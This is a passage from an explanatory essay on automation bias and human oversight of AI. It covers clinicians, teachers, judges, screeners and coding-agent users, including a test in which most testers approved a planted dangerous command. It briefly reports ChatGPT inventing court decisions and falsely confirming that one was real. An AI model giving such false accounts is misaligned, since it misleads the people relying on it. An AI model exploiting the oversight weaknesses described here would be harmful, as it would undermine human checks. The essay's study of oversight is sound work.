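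In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. Being an AI counts against a provider, but greater accuracy or a lower price can outweigh it. In one of their studies, people chose between providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human or robotic mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But the accuracies ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range might well have made accuracy matter most.

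Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes more recent work by the University of Michigan and Michigan State University, in which American adults were more likely to choose medical AI if it performed better, had regulatory approval or came with a clinician. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that accuracy mattered most and that a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%.

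If patients' aversion depends on relative accuracy, it should shrink as medical AI improves and they hear about it. That would be calibration, because they would be responding to a real advantage. The resistance that Longoni and colleagues found also gives little reason to expect caution from professional reviewers, because two of the conditions under which it disappeared were deciding for other people and using AI in a supporting role, and reviewers do both.

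### Why stakes can change preferences more than behaviour

People can turn down an AI adviser without effort, but to reject an answer it has already shown them, they need a reason and perhaps a better answer. Higher stakes motivate them to look for a better answer but don't give them the knowledge to find it.

Patients who prefer a doctor for anything serious could still find a chatbot's advice more convincing when they judge it by its content alone. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing who had written it. They rated AI-generated advice as more trustworthy than doctors' advice, even when the AI was wrong.

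The earlier cost model shows why raising the stakes may not be enough. In its first example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.4%. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.04%. But if the reviewer can recognise only 5% of the errors she looks at, instead of half, the threshold returns to 0.4%. Even if she checks everything, she misses 95% of the errors. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were in a similar position with films they could hardly remember or had never seen.

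These explanations are partly guesswork, because the experiments that described consequences to people measured whom they chose, those on payment measured how people used advice, and none measured both in the same people at low and high stakes. The payments were also tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have a greater effect.

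### Having to answer for a decision

Holding people accountable for accuracy seems to reduce their overreliance on automated aids, including their tendency to accept a recommendation despite contrary evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that found this. But at work, people are often judged on whether their decisions were defensible, and following an approved system is easy to defend. That was part of the appeal of risk-assessment tools for the Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier.

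Suppose a probation officer would get three times as much blame for wrongly overruling a program as for following it when it was wrong. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule it only if she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. Making her more accountable while keeping the three-to-one ratio would make her think harder, but she would still have reason to follow the program when in doubt.

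### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, according to a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

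| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. If the same rates held in a clinic, replacing inexperienced radiologists with very experienced ones would cut wrong ratings after wrong suggestions by about a third.

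The table compares mammogram readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings made with and without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the drop could overstate the effect of the advice. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, and the radiologists were not treating patients. These limits make the exact figures a poor forecast of errors in clinical practice. They are a weaker explanation for the differences between the three groups, which all worked under the same conditions.

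In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false alarms unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

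Each of these percentages comes from 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that very experienced readers are immune. The task may also suit experts better than the mammogram task did, because a false alarm marks a particular spot that an expert can examine again. A wrong category for a whole mammogram doesn't show her where to look or alert her to something the AI has missed.

Radiologists can also categorise an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which doctors training in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates. The estimates did not significantly lower the trainees' accuracy in categorising the images, but they did worsen their management decisions. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had identified the true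 category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

This resembles strong automation bias, since the trainees had seen the evidence and read it correctly. The AI also influenced their decisions about what to do next, which are more consequential, more than it influenced the categories they assigned. Trainees assign categories by a standard scheme, but they have to weigh risks to decide what to do next, and a trainee may feel less entitled to trust her own view of those risks. A hospital that tested only whether its doctors could still read images would not detect this problem.

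### Teachers and the direction of an error

Professionals may also be more willing to accept some errors than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of student work. The teachers saw which of its five answers were right and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposal was too harsh. The rest saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or to an AI system.

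Either proposal was 3 points off. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade on average:

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, the basis for their headline figure of 22%. The AI label made no significant difference for lenient errors.

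Teachers left nearly half of a harsh error in place even when it was a colleague's rather than an AI's, though they only had to count the right answers to fix it. The larger problem here is that people anchor on a grade they have been given, which is not specific to AI as the paper's title suggests. The AI label made this anchoring moderately worse for one kind of error. Teachers also left more of the lenient errors than of the harsh ones, whoever had made them, perhaps because they dislike lowering a student's grade.

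As a group, the teachers were reluctant to let AI grade, yet they corrected an AI's harsh grade less than a colleague's. On a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0 and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.3, although 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. This combination of reluctance and deference is fairly good evidence for the coexistence account.

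It is less clear why harshness matters. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes its effect to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Goulas and colleagues support this with a statistical analysis in which perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But they asked teachers about ability only after the grading was done. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The explanation therefore needs a direct test.

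Patients seem to respond similarly to the direction of advice. American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they needed no medical care than one that told them something was wrong. This can be prudent for patients, since wrongly staying at home may be more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment, but the same reasoning does not justify a teacher accepting an unfairly low grade.

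Advice can also be more persuasive when it fits a prejudice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this effect. It took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped Dutch authorities discriminate against families claiming childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert.

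An organisation that measures only average reliance could miss such patterns. If reviewers correct most errors that favour applicants but few that harm them, their overall record may look acceptable even though nearly all the remaining errors harm applicants.

### Comparing people with different amounts of experience

Teaching experience did not significantly affect how much teachers deferred to the AI. Deference to its harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others were uncertain, so it is too early to conclude that the people most eager to use AI are the worst at overseeing it. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues made the opposite error, giving too little weight to advice of any kind.

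Knowledge of AI may matter more than professional experience. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security identification task. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew somewhat more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people, so their curve does not show that a person moves over time from wariness to overreliance and then to better judgment. If people did change this way, the move to overreliance would support the erosion account, and the later improvement would be reassuring. But the same curve could appear even if nobody had changed. People who dislike AI may avoid learning about it, people who find it exciting may read a little, and people who test software for a living may know a lot and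 have always been careful. In that case, teaching enthusiasts more about AI would not necessarily make them as careful as software testers.

The same caution applies to radiologists. Very experienced radiologists are older, and those who were bad at the job may have left it. Most of them also learned to read scans without AI, so their resistance to wrong suggestions may come from years of unaided practice. Someone who trains with AI from her first day could have as many years of experience in 2046 but much less unaided practice. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors' unaided performance declined after they repeatedly deferred to AI.

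Hospitals could test whether learning with AI affects how well trainees catch its errors. They could randomly assign trainees to read their first few thousand scans with or without AI, then give both groups the same scans with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. If the trainees who had learned without AI caught more of the errors, a hospital that wanted doctors who could oversee AI well in twenty years would have to keep some unaided reading in its training, even if AI-assisted reading were more accurate in the meantime.

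## Records of use and accident reports from deployed systems

Few of the experiments so far followed anyone for longer than a day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Company logs and hospital records can therefore show changes that most experiments are too short to detect, but they are harder to interpret. People usually choose for themselves how to use the AI, and the AI, its users and their tasks all change over time.

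### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code edits software and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could change the settings to let it run without asking and interrupt it if something looked wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, and users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

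One reading is that oversight weakens with experience because users stop looking at actions they used to check. Anthropic prefers the reading that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who is asked to approve each action can refuse it, so she seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in as it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

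The interruption rate can't settle this, partly because turns differ in length. Suppose a beginner's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the beginner interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the beginner makes 10 interruptions per 1,000 actions and the experienced user makes 4.5. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but stops the agent less than half as often per action. These turn lengths are invented, and the typical turn in Anthropic's data stayed at around 45 seconds. But the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

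Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. A rising interruption rate shows that people are paying some attention, but it doesn't measure what share of the agent's errors they catch.

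The most experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People that keen on the tool may have auto-approved readily in their first week. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Following the same users from their first session would remove the first problem but not the other two.

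The agent's longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only reason users gave the agent more freedom. This is evidence against an extreme version of the calibration account, in which people adjust as soon as the machine changes. But calibrated users would also need time to find out what a new model can do, so the rise would be smooth in their case too.

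Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions would fall if staff were adjusting their trust to the agent's better performance, but also if they were becoming less vigilant regardless of performance. A period in which the agent got worse could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's report doesn't include one.

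*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by Stanford researchers, analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and that rate stayed stable. Far more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did so after about 46% of prompts, and about as often when the agent wrote all the code.

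These figures support Anthropic's reading, since developers who delegated nearly all the writing still objected to much of the result. But the 46% is approximate, because the developers had volunteered to share their work and an AI model classified their objections.

People can object only to problems they notice, and some defects cause no visible trouble. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the saved code. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Users also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything than when they shared the writing (65% against 56%). Baumann and colleagues say this could mean that the agent's code was better suited to the task or that users looked at it less closely. The projects also differed, so the extra vulnerabilities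 don't prove that users reviewed the code less carefully, but they do show that users can object to an agent's work and still save insecure code.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

People seem to review an agent's plans much more closely than its requests for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

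The 97% acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. The 39% does not measure how often users catch flawed plans, since a user can reject a sound plan because she wants something else. But the contrast makes it unlikely that users simply accept whatever the agent shows them. A plan describes what the agent is about to do with their project, and they usually have an opinion about that. A permission request interrupts their work over a single command, often a technical one, and they nearly always approve it.

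Many users had arranged to see fewer permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without permission, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost anything. The share with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The growth may mean that users are becoming less careful. But a rule stays in place until someone deletes it, so the share can also rise as users spend longer with the product, even if they remain just as careful about the requests they still see.

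Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles the laboratory results on monitoring gauges.

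Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% later. How little they checked at the start matters more than the later decline, because the erosion account predicts careful checking that fades with experience. They may have learned to click through such requests at their own jobs, in which case their checking had faded before the study began.

The decline may reflect differences between the testers who saw a dangerous command early and those who saw one late. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose that careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 5%. If 60% of the people tested early were careful, the early rate would be 17%. If only hurried testers got through 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody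 had become less alert. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning how many requests each tester sees before the dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

The 13.6% may also be a poor estimate of what developers do in their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code. A week after publishing the results, it began replacing the requests with an automated check, by default, for most individual and team subscribers. An independent replication on real projects would be valuable, but the result would have to be several times higher for this kind of approval to count as a strong safeguard.

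### Judges who went back to their own judgment

Reliance on a deployed system can also fade. From 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, and the share of defendants they released rose slightly. Over the following years, they gradually returned towards their old habits.

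The judges' reliance on the scores faded over time, which is the reverse of what the erosion account predicts. This doesn't fit the calibration account well either, unless the scores had become less accurate or the judges had learned that the scores were worse than expected. Habit seems a simpler explanation, since a judge who has set bail in her own way for years can treat a new score as one more document in the file.

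Officials who override an algorithm do not always use good judgment. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. In the article, Stevenson explained that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Auditors who treated overrides as a sign of healthy oversight would have counted these discriminatory decisions in the judges' favor.

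The scores also had faults. The Intercept reported that Kentucky's tool rated people without a permanent address as a high risk for missing court, although a charity was helping its homeless clients attend. A judge who knew about that help had a good reason to override the score. Because judges were free to override the tool, they could correct its mistakes but also make new ones.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, argues that many researchers assume without evidence that judges and police officers follow such tools uncritically. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), Esthappan interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically, to manage conflicting pressures on them. This makes reliance harder to measure from court records, because if a judge cites a score when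 it supports what she already wanted to do and ignores it otherwise, she will often agree with it without having relied on it.

### Screeners who departed from faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced some of the best evidence that workers can resist a machine's errors. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. For some of the highest scores, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the program had misread some of its inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

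De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. The tool influenced decisions. Among reports that should have received one of the highest scores, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%.

But staff didn't follow the faulty scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second.

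Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the program had wrongly placed in the group needing a supervisor's approval, not much below the 66% for the whole group. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. Perhaps staff were more willing to add an investigation than to drop one, because an unnecessary visit is usually less harmful than leaving a child in danger.

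These results could have occurred without anyone on the staff noticing that a score was wrong. Someone who weighs the phone call, the family's records and the score together will depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one, because the other evidence conflicts with it. This is encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer with her own evidence can reduce the harm from a machine's errors without identifying them. But the fault could also continue for some time, because staff who quietly worked around a strange score had no particular reason to report it.

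### Why screeners caught more than the coding testers

The hotline staff had evidence independent of the score. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information that the program had misread. A developer who sees a permission request has the text of the command and what she remembers about the project. To judge an unfamiliar command properly, she has to stop and investigate, often by asking the same agent what the command does.

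Workloads differed greatly. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from three years, or about 11 a day for the whole hotline, after excluding those where staff had no real choice. Anthropic says a single developer can face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. A screener can spend several minutes on a family, but a developer who spent two minutes on each of 200 requests would need nearly seven hours a day.

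Responsibility probably also matters. A screener who wrongly dismisses a report may have left a child in danger, and a judge has to answer for releasing someone who commits another crime. The paid testers had no such worry. But responsibility doesn't always lead people to judge independently of the tool. The county made it harder to reject a high score than to accept one, which gives an unsure screener another reason to follow the tool.

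The judges, screeners and developers all got incomplete feedback. A Kentucky judge learns only about the defendants she releases, just as the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's example learns only from the biopsies she performs. If the judge follows a tool that recommends release, she is more likely to hear about its failures than its successes, which could help explain why the judges drifted back to their earlier habits. Screeners learn more from the reports they investigate than from those they dismiss. A developer notices a command that deletes her work, but may never find out about one that copies a password to the wrong place.

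This comparison is partly guesswork, because the people, tools and tasks all differed and no study varied them one at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the hotline also succeeded because its staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. If not, the county's safeguard would weaken as experienced staff left, even if the remaining staff were as careful as before.

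### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Oversight can also weaken if people lose the skill they need to judge a machine's work, as Trattner's model suggests. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the search.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards,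 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. If a few months of using AI could weaken their unaided work, it could presumably weaken other people's.

The cause is in dispute because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, longer-term trends and a change in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for why patients had come, which was unknown for 37% of them.

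A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | What they counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
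|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Patients with an adenoma | 28.4% | Not in the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their higher rate afterwards could be due to chance and differences between patients, so it isn't evidence that they learned anything lasting from the AI. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the later rate less reliable.

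The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A fall of 2 or 3 percentage points would be consistent with both, since the margins of error allow a fall of up to about 5 points for the experienced Norwegian doctors and one as small as 1.6 points in Poland. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change, so the doctors may have been missing mostly small or less dangerous growths, some of which would not have counted in Norway.

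The Polish doctors may also have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 28 years of practice, but long enough to get used to a program that points them out and to search a little less actively when it is off. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly worried that specialists might put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI. The Norwegian doctors worked for months after AI was removed, so any lapse in attention had time to pass.

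Smaller or longer studies tend to be reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a long-term study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study had only six doctors.

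Even if the Polish fall was real, patients might still gain from AI overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises by 8.1 points with AI and falls by 6.0 without it, a clinic's overall detection rate rises when it uses AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies. But the 8.1-point estimate may be too high if the same doctors worked both with and without AI in those trials, the problem Wang and Baiocchi describe.

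When the AI misses a growth, the doctor using it may still find it. Neither study measured how often this happens, which is the important question for oversight. A doctor who searches less well without AI would probably also find fewer of the growths it misses, but this is an inference.

Skilled people can also do worse with AI for reasons unrelated to deference or lost skill. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some customer-service staff an AI assistant whose suggestions they could ignore. Among the fifth of staff with the best ratings beforehand, those with the assistant received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these workers, because they spent longer away from each conversation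 while handling others. A manager who saw only the drop in quality might have wrongly blamed overreliance.

### Accidents that a person was supposed to prevent

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure of oversight in much more detail than a company's usage logs allow. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator in an emergency, and the operator was looking at her phone.

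The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and having no adequate way to deal with complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left nobody to notice if that person stopped watching. The operator's job closely resembled monitoring gauges in the laboratory studies, except that she had to do it for hours and had her phone within reach.

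Lawyers who file invented citations, by contrast, have plenty of time to check them. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had said yes. A search in a legal database would have exposed the problem within minutes, so this was overreliance. Such filings have continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about them, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025.

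Sometimes investigators have not established whether AI contributed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports, citing US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which had helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

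The explanations for the Minab strike would call for different remedies. If officers accepted a recommendation without looking at evidence that contradicted it, closer review might have saved the children. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have carefully checked the recommendation against the file and found that they agreed. She would have needed a separate, more recent source, much as the hotline staff in Pennsylvania needed the phone call. At more than 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, officers may have had little time to look for another source, although many people could have shared the work.

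### Why accident reports cannot give rates

Accident reports can show how a human check failed, but not how often such checks fail, because they leave out the occasions when someone braked in time or looked up a false citation and deleted it. An inquiry nearly always finds that the last human check failed, because otherwise there would have been no accident. An operator who misses one emergency in a hundred and one who misses half of them can therefore leave identical reports.

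The number of accidents can also rise just because people use the technology more, even if each use becomes safer, as in the earlier example of the review agency. Charlotin's list has no count of all the filings in which lawyers used AI, so its growth can't show whether lawyers are checking less.

Such a list includes only the errors that somebody notices. Judges who have read about invented cases now look for them, which raises the count even if lawyers behave as before. Better AI may lower the count, because a model that stops inventing cases might still cite a real one for something the court never decided, and a busy judge is less likely to notice that.

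To estimate a rate, researchers would have to examine ordinary cases as well as disasters. They could draw a random sample of court filings, check every citation and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI. Uber could have done something similar before the crash with its recordings of operators inside the cars, which would have shown how often they looked away on trips when nothing went wrong. The safety board found that Uber rarely reviewed the recordings.

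## Legal duties to oversee AI, and trials of ways to keep people checking

Uber's operator could have braked, and the New York lawyers could have looked up every citation. Lawmakers who require human oversight of AI are counting on people to check its work and step in when needed. Researchers have tested several ways to encourage this, mostly in experiments lasting less than an hour.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

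The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in education, criminal proceedings and asylum decisions, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that supplies such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system.

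The provider must also enable the people overseeing a system "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt from this requirement if the law considers it disproportionate.

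The second person helps less if both people make the same mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9% get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both people, 30% still get through.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private college that bought an admissions program in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the duty ever applying,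 unless the program's design changed significantly.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act requires awareness of it but not prevention. They also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider has to enable awareness, but the organisation using the system (the deployer) decides how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to reviewers who override the system. The deployer must assign competent people, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of automation bias.

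The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody knows what it was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. That research would then considerably affect what companies have to do.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

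In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people have not been shown to be able to provide the oversight these policies require. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, he argued, requiring them to do so gives false reassurance, makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and lets governments blame the overseeing official when something goes wrong.

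Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. Under Green's proposal, the public could then review and approve that justification. This would shift the burden of proof, because many existing policies only require an agency to include a person in the process.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee a system, not merely be present, so a regulator could treat a failure to show effective oversight as a reason to keep the system off the market. Human oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards, and is particularly important under the Act for risks that remain after the others have been applied. People can also be useful without catching every error. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania reduced the harm from a faulty tool, and someone who can stop a system can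 limit the damage once a failure becomes obvious.

This reply answers Green's objection only if regulators ask for evidence that the reviewers of a particular system catch its errors, rather than accepting a warning on the screen and a stop button as enough to comply. Much therefore depends on whether warnings and similar measures work.

### Warnings about possible errors

A warning is the easiest way to make people aware of automation bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image of tissue contained more dark or more light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

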